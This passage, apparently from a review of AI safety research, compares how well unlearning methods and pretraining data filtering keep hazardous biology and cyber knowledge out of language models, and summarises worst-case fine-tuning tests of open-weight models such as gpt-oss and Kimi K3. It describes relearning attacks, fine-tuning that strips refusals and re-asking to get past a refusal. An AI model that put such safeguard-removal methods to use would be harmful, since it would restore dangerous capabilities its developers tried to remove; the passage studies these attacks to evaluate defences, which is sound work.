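| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
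| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 |

With CIR and MCU, relearning recovered 18 per cent of the lost cybersecurity accuracy and 9 per cent of the lost biology accuracy, and unlearning lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. The relearning attack made 100 passes through the training split of the facts, about 490 short sentences for cybersecurity and 350 for biology. These results are much better than RMU's, and adding MCU also reduced recovery in Gemma and Qwen models.

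Most of the improvement came from CIR, though. Adding MCU to plain MLP breaking lowered the relearned cybersecurity score only from 55.8 to 52.0 per cent. SAM beat MCU on cybersecurity but did worse on biology, so it isn't clear which addition is better. The held-out parts contain only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of directions to remove partly by how well the model resisted the same attack, which may make the result look better than it is. Removing two directions gave a relearned biology score of 36.7 per cent, worse than not using MCU, while removing four gave 24.3 per cent.

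Results for SAM also show how much a defence's measured strength can depend on who tests it. Li and colleagues found that a model trained with NPO and SAM scored 35.6 per cent on cybersecurity after their attack. Xiao and colleagues ran a longer attack on a different model trained with the same combination, and its score rose from 27.7 to 57.7 per cent, a full recovery.

#### Cutting connections

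Chen and colleagues set to zero the weights that are active on the forget set and less active on the retain set. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, extraction strength was 0.068 after this pruning and 0.147 after fine-tuning on both sets. Pruning was the most resistant method they tried, but the model's general usefulness score was 0.499, compared with 0.658 for a model trained without the forget set. On a larger Qwen model, pruning lowered the cybersecurity score from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent and the MMLU score from 78.8 to 66.8.

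Chen and colleagues also warn against treating a large change in the weights as a sign that unlearning will last. Random damage also changes the weights a lot, and a badly damaged model has little ability left to recover.

### How test choices change the verdict

Two studies applied the unlearning method RMU to Zephyr-7B and reached opposite conclusions. Ataee and Triantafillou found that the average hazardous-knowledge score rose from 26 to 54 per cent, almost exactly its original level, while Li and colleagues found that it stayed near 34 per cent.

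| | Ataee and Triantafillou | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates | About 65, in batches of 4 | 150, in batches of 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000004 |
| What the attack trained | Adapters on the layers used for unlearning | All weights |
| Attack data | 50 documents from the forget set | Documents left out of the unlearning |

The attack with more updates and more data recovered much less. The learning rate, the choice of documents, the use of adapters and differences in how the two groups ran RMU may all be reasons, but the results don't show how much each one contributed.

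Each of these attacks used one learning rate on WMDP. A real attacker could try several and keep the best result, so testing a range of learning rates is fairer. This matters especially for gradient sealing, because a higher learning rate can make up for weaker gradients. Common optimisers such as Adam make much of this correction automatically, since they divide each update by the recent size of the gradient.

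The kind of attack data can change the result even more. After RMU, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an extraction strength of 0.054. Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.123 by fine-tuning on retained data, to 0.139 with forgotten data, and to 0.755 with both. An evaluator who tried only one kind of data would have missed most of the recovery. The mixed set may have worked better because it gave the model more training, or because the retained data helped repair it.

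When two unlearning methods start from different accuracies, the one that regains less accuracy under attack can still end with the higher score. In Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity test, RMU with CIR and MCU rose 11.6 points, from 31.7 to 43.3 per cent, while MLP breaking with CIR rose 17.0 points, from 20.2 to 37.2 per cent. The first method looks better by gain, but the second leaves the model with less hazardous knowledge after the attack. A starting score well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on a four-option test is also suspicious, because a model that avoids the right answer must be able to recognise it. To control for starting accuracy, Xiao and colleagues compare versions with almost identical starting scores, and MCU still comes out ahead.

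Recovery can rise and then fall during training, so the result depends on when it is measured. Yoon and colleagues re-examined BLUR, an earlier benchmark in which recovery was stronger with data closer to the forgotten topic. BLUR measured every model after one pass through its dataset, but the datasets differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the highest score reached during training, most of the advantage of closer data disappeared.

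Without a retrained control, it is hard to know what score an unlearned model should get. On one part of TOFU, a 1-billion-parameter control trained without data on the removed authors still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, presumably because parts of them are easy to guess. After unlearning with BLADE (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), the probability was 0.002. The study's combined score treats a lower probability as better, and BLADE's score of 0.808 is above the control's 0.655. A probability so far below the control's is better evidence of suppression than of removal.

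### Three claims and the evidence for them

A developer who says that a model has unlearned something may mean one of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that a model no longer outputs the unlearned knowledge can be tested without fine-tuning. The test should include many phrasings, other languages, jailbreak prompts and repeated sampling, because a model can fail on one wording and succeed on another. Developers should also test the compressed versions that people will run, since reducing the precision of a model's weights has restored unlearned knowledge. They should check that the model still performs well on general and neighbouring subjects, because otherwise it may just be broken. BLADE did well against rephrased questions and jailbreaks, but Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the original forget set can restore the knowledge. Passing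 these tests may still be enough for a company that keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning.

A claim that unlearned knowledge is hard to restore needs a stated training budget and a recovery threshold, such as "below 35 per cent after training on up to 10,000 unique examples". The tests should cover several learning rates, both full fine-tuning and adapters, and training on forgotten, retained, related and similarly worded data, separately and in combination. Because an attacker needs only one successful run, the reported result should be the highest score reached at any point in any run, provided the model is still useful at that point.

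The number of examples needed to restore the knowledge should also be compared with the number a retrained control needs to learn it. Suppose the control needs 20,000 examples to reach 50 per cent on a test. If the unlearned model gets there with 50, unlearning has provided almost no protection. If it needs 10,000, an attacker needs half as much data as it would take to teach the subject from the beginning, which may be a worthwhile obstacle even though some of the knowledge clearly remains.

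To support a claim that the knowledge is gone, an unlearned model would have to behave like a retrained control at every fine-tuning budget, both on the facts used for fine-tuning and on those left out. None of the methods Chen and colleagues tested meets this standard. With the 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on both sets raised the control's extraction strength only from 0.064 to 0.082, while their pruned model reached 0.147 and RMU reached 0.755.

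Classifiers that use a model's activations can add evidence, but their results are easy to misinterpret. Rupa and Andy found that some training reversed the classifier's answers, so it was wrong almost every time. An auditor who saw accuracy near zero might conclude that no knowledge was left, even though swapping the two labels would make the classifier almost perfect. A positive result can also mislead. Part of the signal also appeared in a network with random weights, and detecting that a model has memorised a text is not the same as recovering the text.

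Retraining a control model for TOFU takes little compute, because facts about the invented authors enter the model only through fine-tuning. Hazardous biology is spread through the pretraining corpus, so the equivalent control is a model pretrained on filtered data. A developer without such a model can still measure how hard it is to restore the knowledge, but has no good way to show that the knowledge is gone.

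## Keeping knowledge out of pretraining

In *pretraining data filtering*, developers remove a subject from the corpus before training, so the model should learn little about it. Unlearning, by contrast, starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. Anyone who wants to restore a filtered subject has to teach it to the model, which usually takes far more data than elicitation.

Estimates of how much fine-tuning data it takes to restore filtered knowledge differ by a factor of about 3,000. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still substantially resistant to relearning it after about 305 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, needed only about 100,000 tokens to cancel the effect of document filtering by their measure. Much of the difference comes from how each study defines recovery.

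### Filtering whole documents

A document filter scores each document by how likely it is to be about the unwanted subject and deletes those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises *recall*, the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, but usually lowers *precision*, the share of deleted documents that were unwanted.

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter for biology related to weapons. In the first stage, a program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on the subject. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small classifier scored the rest and rejected those above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the compute that went into training.

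The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions. The two-stage filter had a smaller role than its prominence in the paper suggests, because they used it only for the last 50 billion tokens of one model, which they call weakly filtered. For all other filtering, they deleted every document that the keyword search flagged. This removed 8.4 per cent of the strongly filtered model's documents in the first phase and 9.4 per cent in the second. The two-stage filter removed 5.0 per cent of the weakly filtered model's documents in the second phase.

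The table shows accuracy in per cent on WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. The last column leaves out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

| Model | All questions | Questions without obvious shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9 | 34.7 |

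The filtered models still beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This may reflect subtler shortcuts, knowledge of ordinary biology or documents that the filter missed. In a harder version of the test, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options, and the filtered models scored at about chance. General ability barely changed. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7 per cent on MMLU, compared with 45.7 for the unfiltered one.

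### Ten thousand steps of biology

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology papers for 10,000 steps, in two runs that changed every weight and two that trained adapters. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than models protected by circuit-breaking, a method applied after pretraining to scramble the processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking. We would expect this if the filtered models lacked the knowledge and circuit-breaking had only suppressed it.

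The paper also lists the largest attacks in ten earlier studies that tried to recover hazardous biology from models with at least a billion parameters. The table names each study by its first author, or by both authors if there were two.

| Study | Most unique examples | Largest batch | Most steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan (2025) | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Hu (2024) | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Sheshadri (2024) | 2 | 2 | 20 |
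| Che (2025) | 128 | 64 | 16 |
| Łucki (2024) | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Qian (2025) | 735 | 4 | 1,470 |
| Deeb and Roger (2024) | 628 | 4 | 1,570 |
| Muhamed (2025) | 1,273 | 32 | 398 |
| Tamirisa (2024) | 54,258 | 128 | 500 |
| Qi (2024) | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

These are the budgets that researchers tested, and some attacks succeeded well before using them up. Multiplying steps by batch size gives 160,000 examples processed in the largest attack on the filtered models, about 2.5 times the maximum of 64,000 for Tamirisa or Qi. The paper's claim of a more than tenfold improvement refers to how long filtering lasts compared with safeguards added after pretraining, not to the size of the attack.

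O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, although nobody knows how much an attacker would need to spend on good enough data.

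### When the answer is in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it, because the model can still read and reason. For example, if filtering had removed the manual for the Orrin 7 lock from a model's training data, a user could paste in the relevant page and ask how the mechanism works.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question and options. In the open-book version, they also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. Filtered models did well on the open-book version.

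Circuit-breaking made models worse at using the abstract. Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model combined the two kinds of protection, and also did better than filtering alone at resisting worked examples in the prompt and direct changes to the model's activations. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

How much this matters depends on what the user lacks. If a search engine can find the passage, the user could read it without the model, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little. That seems right for a single fact in an abstract, but it is less clear for a long task in which a capable model could find, compare and apply hundreds of passages. The test did not cover such tasks.

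### Filtering individual tokens

Document filters are crude because useful and unwanted material often appear in the same document. A news report about a football match may include two sentences on treating a knee injury, and a document filter must either delete the whole report or keep the medical sentences.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve neighbouring knowledge, especially biology. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They marked tokens that strongly activated several medical features, then trained a smaller classifier to recognise such tokens across the whole corpus. Only half the tokens in documents classed as medical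 were medical.

They tested two forms of token filtering:

- In *loss masking*, the model can still read medical tokens as context, but training does not reward it for predicting them.
- In *token removal*, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model neither reads nor predicts it.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed medical prediction as much as document filtering did, but harmed biology less. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with either form of filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One token-filtered model, trained with loss masking, listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism.

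The paper's most striking figure is a 7,000-fold compute slowdown for the largest model trained with token removal. It comes from the ratio

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times. These figures measure how much pretraining on the subject the model has effectively lost, so a 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much data. In this series of models, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model about 84 times smaller, with roughly 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extending the unfiltered models' curve below the sizes measured.

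Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their loss matched that of the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts internal activations. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. RMU had looked strongest before fine-tuning, with a medical loss three times that of token removal, but most of this advantage vanished within a few steps.

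### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering can only delete the documents that a classifier finds. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) propose *Selective Gradient Masking*, which also tries to deal with the documents that the classifier misses. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and deletes that part after training.

The method divides the training text into three groups:

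| Text | What happens in training |
| --- | --- |
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Only the reserved parameters change |
| Labelled as safe | The model runs with the reserved parameters set to zero, so only the others change |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All parameters can change |

The safe examples teach the model to work without the reserved parameters. The uncertain examples matter most for unwanted text that the classifier missed. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise, this text tends to change them more than the rest of the network, even without a label. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

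Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw about 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so only about 0.7 per cent of the exposure had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but the experiment tested only a narrow range of sizes.

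A more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia. The unwanted subject was biology, and the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to reach the same biology loss as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
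| --- | --- |
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles only | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Selective Gradient Masking therefore matched the stricter filter while letting the model learn from the neighbouring subjects. It also slowed general learning by as much as losing 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute would. This slower learning may explain some of the resistance, because the masked model and a less trained version of the biology-only model with the same general loss recovered at similar rates late in the attack.

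### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Developers can also change the facts in the deleted documents and train the model on the false versions. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology papers in the last phase of pretraining. It worked no better than filtering alone and often raised scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests. They suspect that the false papers still taught the model the vocabulary, which helped it exploit shortcuts in the questions.

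Glarou and Jaggi use gradient ascent instead, in a method they call DETER. The model trains on a filtered corpus as usual, but after every 50 ordinary updates it takes one step that makes medical text harder to predict. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of update are

ordinary update: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on retained text)

suppression update: θ ← θ + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

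Here θ stands for the model's weights, η is the learning rate, and c sets the strength of the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi set c to 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The medical text comes from the documents the filter removed.

Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but here the ordinary updates restore general ability between suppression steps. The two kinds of update need separate optimiser records, the running averages of past gradients that determine the next update. In a small model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 with shared records and by 0.57 with separate ones, yet the shared version was no harder to fine-tune on medicine. Suppression adds about 2 per cent to the compute and at least a third to the memory needed for the weights and optimiser records.

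The main results come from models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. An attacker fine-tunes each one on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until its loss on other PubMed papers matches that of an unfiltered model. The table covers the largest size. Its last two columns show how much higher the loss on correct answers was, before the attack, than in the unfiltered model. A high figure means good suppression in the medicine column but collateral damage in the biology column.

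| Method | PubMed tokens to match the unfiltered model | Relative to document filtering | Medical questions | Biology questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| RMU, applied to the filtered model | 0.15 million | 1.5 | +4.69 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | +3.04 | +1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 | +4.09 | +0.59 |

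Overcoming DETER took about twenty times as much fine-tuning data as overcoming document filtering, and DETER did less damage to biology knowledge than RMU or token filtering. But the amount of data was still tiny. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so by this measure document filtering lasted about two and a half steps and DETER about 51. The 2.09 million tokens needed to overcome DETER are equivalent to about 300 papers of 7,000 tokens each.

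DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3-fold at 113 million parameters to 20-fold at 1.03 billion. Glarou and Jaggi present this as favourable scaling, but the larger models were also pretrained on more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The fine-tuning needed to undo DETER was about 0.017 per cent of pretraining for the smallest model and 0.010 per cent for the largest. The growing advantage therefore doesn't show that larger models need more fine-tuning relative to their pretraining to undo DETER.

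### Why the token counts differ so much

The results for RMU seem to conflict. The table converts each study's results into multiples of the tokens that RMU needed.

| Method | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion | Shilov and colleagues, 254 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 0.7 | 6.5 to 7.1 |
| Token filtering | 13 | 1.5 | Not tested |

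RMU outlasted document filtering only in the middle column, where Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that was already filtered. An attacker who undid RMU there would still have a model with little medical training. Rathi and Radford appear to have applied RMU to an unfiltered model, which still had the medical knowledge. The middle column therefore measures what RMU adds to filtering, while the first column compares RMU with filtering.

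This can't explain everything, because token filtering lasted nearly nine times as long as document filtering in the first study and only about twice as long in the second, and neither comparison involves RMU. The second study used a stricter document filter, which removed 99 per cent of medical documents, so token filtering had less room to improve on it. Rathi and Radford also built their medical test text by removing unrelated tokens from the papers, and probably used it to measure recovery, which would make their threshold depend more on medical content. Model size and optimiser may also matter.

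The much larger gap, between 100,000 tokens and 305 million, has a different explanation. The attacker's target was the loss of an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned on medical papers. Before fine-tuning, the document-filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's. Both had learned from educational web pages, so fine-tuning could lower either model's loss on PubMed just by getting it used to how medical papers are written.

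Suppose that 80 per cent of the tokens in a paper depend mainly on academic style and 20 per cent on medical knowledge:

| Model | Loss on style tokens | Loss on medical tokens | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 2.50 | 4.00 | 2.80 |
| Filtered | 2.50 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Filtered, after learning the style | 2.25 | 5.00 | 2.80 |

In this invented case, the filtered model reaches the threshold without learning any medicine. Something similar seems to have happened in the real experiment. Glarou and Jaggi tested models on medical questions once their PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. The table gives the excess loss on correct answers for models with 521 million parameters.

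| Method | Before fine-tuning | When PubMed loss matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| RMU, applied to the filtered model | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The document-filtered model had supposedly recovered, but it was no better at medical questions than before. Its excess loss of 1.54 means that it gave each token of a correct answer, on a geometric average, about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. RMU had lost almost all its extra protection by this point. The models with 113 and 224 million parameters showed the same pattern for both methods.

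O'Brien and colleagues judged recovery by whether models could answer factual questions, so the attack had to teach facts. Their result of 305 million tokens is therefore compatible with the 100,000 tokens in *DETER*, and neither number is a general estimate of how much data it takes to undo document filtering. The studies also used different domains, model sizes and learning rates, and the learning rate can greatly change how long a safeguard seems to last. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.00002, while Rathi and Radford searched for the fastest rate for each model and settled on 0.0005 for their largest. A wider search might have found a faster attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

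The Wikipedia results fit this account. The pretraining data, attack data and test all came from the same encyclopedia. The filtered models had already learned its style from articles on other subjects, so they could reach the threshold only by learning biology. The original corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and undoing the stricter filter took 92 million, or two-thirds as many. How demanding a test it is to match a loss therefore depends on what else a model can learn from the attack data.

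The choice of threshold also affects DETER's lead. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest model to about 16 million tokens. At the end, the DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model, but it was now about as good as the token-filtered model, even though DETER had a ninefold advantage over token filtering in the PubMed test.

### Why toxicity is harder to filter out

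Filtering seems to work better on precise knowledge than on tendencies such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies, one of them by Maini and colleagues (2025), in which safety-trained models sometimes resisted harmful prompts less well if toxic or harmful text had been filtered out of their pretraining data.

The researchers attacked two of Maini's models, one filtered and one unfiltered, each with 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers for five passes. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. When the researchers instead put examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the filtered model was much more vulnerable on average. Circuit-breaking protected both models.

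A likely reason is that tendencies need little specific information. A model can write an insult using ordinary words and grammar, and a few examples show it what kind of reply to give, but it can't work out the mechanism of an unfamiliar lock this way. Precise facts also tend to appear in a small share of documents, so a filter is more likely to catch most of those documents. Safety training may even need some harmful text in pretraining so that the model can recognise what it should refuse.

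Rathi and Radford checked whether filtering medicine would cause the same problem. They trained chat models to refuse medical questions and answer others. After token removal, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes the task easier because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text can't be recognized this way because its words also appear in harmless sentences.

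If this explanation is right, filtered models should have trouble with finer distinctions within the missing subject. Token-filtered models were indeed worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might find it hard to make such a model refuse some medical questions and answer others.

The evidence for a general divide between knowledge and tendencies is still limited. The toxicity and biology experiments used different corpora, filters and model sizes, and O'Brien and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. A stronger test would remove toxic text and biology text from the same corpus and attack the resulting models in the same way.

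### Labelling errors and lost knowledge

Missed documents matter because a model can learn from a small amount of text. In the Spanish experiment, ordinary filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few per cent of the Spanish documents. Rathi and Radford added random errors to their token labels and found that the first few did the most harm. Filtering was also about ten times less effective, by their compute measure, when they started it 40 per cent of the way through training.

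Developers can lower the threshold to catch more target documents, but then they delete more useful text. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the target documents in a test set, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. Its terms include "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", which are common in ordinary medical writing. To catch 99 per cent of medical documents, Glarou and Jaggi had to discard a fifth of their corpus, and again fewer than half of the discarded documents were medical. Errors do more harm with DETER, because the model may also train against useful documents that the classifier mislabelled.

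General benchmarks can miss this loss. In the billion-parameter models, document filtering slightly improved prediction of general text, partly because such text made up more of the training, but it made the models worse at answering biology questions. Rathi and Radford argue that larger models can make up for aggressive filtering by learning more from the useful text that remains. This won't help with facts that appear only in the deleted documents.

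A developer who keeps the weights private could limit the damage by offering a filtered model to the public and a fuller one to trusted users. Selective Gradient Masking produces both in a single training run, because the model has the sensitive knowledge until the developer deletes the part reserved for it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of the missing material.

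### Proxy tests and frontier scale

None of these experiments tested whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. WMDP-Bio covers only background facts, and the other studies used medicine, general biology or Spanish. Medicine is much broader than weapon-making and appears in far more documents. A narrow subject might be easier to remove because it involves less text, or harder because a few missed papers could contain most of the important information.

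A filter for knowledge may also miss text that teaches the skills needed to use that knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that some influential passages may not mention the unwanted subject. A model trained without papers on a particular pathogen could still learn laboratory planning, statistics and troubleshooting from harmless sources, and a test of isolated facts would not measure those skills.

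The largest model in the four studies had 6.9 billion parameters and was weak for its size. Its unfiltered version scored 52.8 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 72.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, which had far more training. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt.

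Companies that build frontier models are best placed to settle this, because they can compare filtered and unfiltered models at a useful size. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, several developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining, but none had published precisely what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result.

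## What the numbers mean for publishing model weights

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its Claude models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It could do this because the models ran on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept running, changing and sharing them.

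A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, ban customers and repair safeguards when someone gets round them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights.

Evaluators of a hosted model can mostly test what it does under the company's controls. For an open-weight model, they have to estimate what someone else could make it do and what data that person would need, which a test score alone doesn't show. Suppose three open-weight models all score 0 out of 50 on the questions about the Orrin 7 lock. One refuses to answer, one has unlearned the service manual, and one never saw the manual because its developer filtered it out of pretraining. An attacker might need ten examples to stop the first from refusing and 50 documents to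 restore the second's knowledge, but would have to find the manual, or something equivalent, to teach the third.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate harm mainly from how often a model refused unsafe requests. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers also tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

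They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could fine-tune gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. In this role, they used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while it kept its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

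The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" capability threshold of its safety framework in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
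| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the rest; about equal on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not tested |

Most of the biology gain came from ending the model's refusals and letting it use the browser. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

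In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had no refusals to remove on the test tasks, and the browser rarely helped. The model failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints. It usually made general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. More hacking examples would probably not have fixed these, so the amount of specialist data was not the main limit here. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level set. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

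OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. If the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks with the 0.1 power of the amount of data, halving the data raises that part by only 7 per cent, so the similar performance is not very surprising. Removing nearly all the data on a subject would raise the loss much more.

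OpenAI released gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision. They concluded that the model might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but did not significantly advance the frontier.

The test has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools and did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the tasks that matter. The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, but this errs on the side of caution because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

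The result also depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below "High". The test shows how far one well-funded attempt got, but does not establish the smallest budget needed to get that far. As with failed attempts to expose hidden abilities, a different procedure might have got further.

### What developers and governments tested in 2026

The American company Thinking Machines Lab followed a similar plan for Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters released on 15 July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests on versions of the model with refusals suppressed. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities and gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that Inkling posed no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

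Government testers have mostly measured models as their developers supplied them. UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The true gap may be a little smaller, since UK AISI made no special effort to improve the models' scores. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

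In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
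| Software flaws, out of 41, for which the model wrote an attack that ran its own code | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the cyber tasks. The published assessment describes no fine-tuning, so the model's scores are best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could get from the weights. Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

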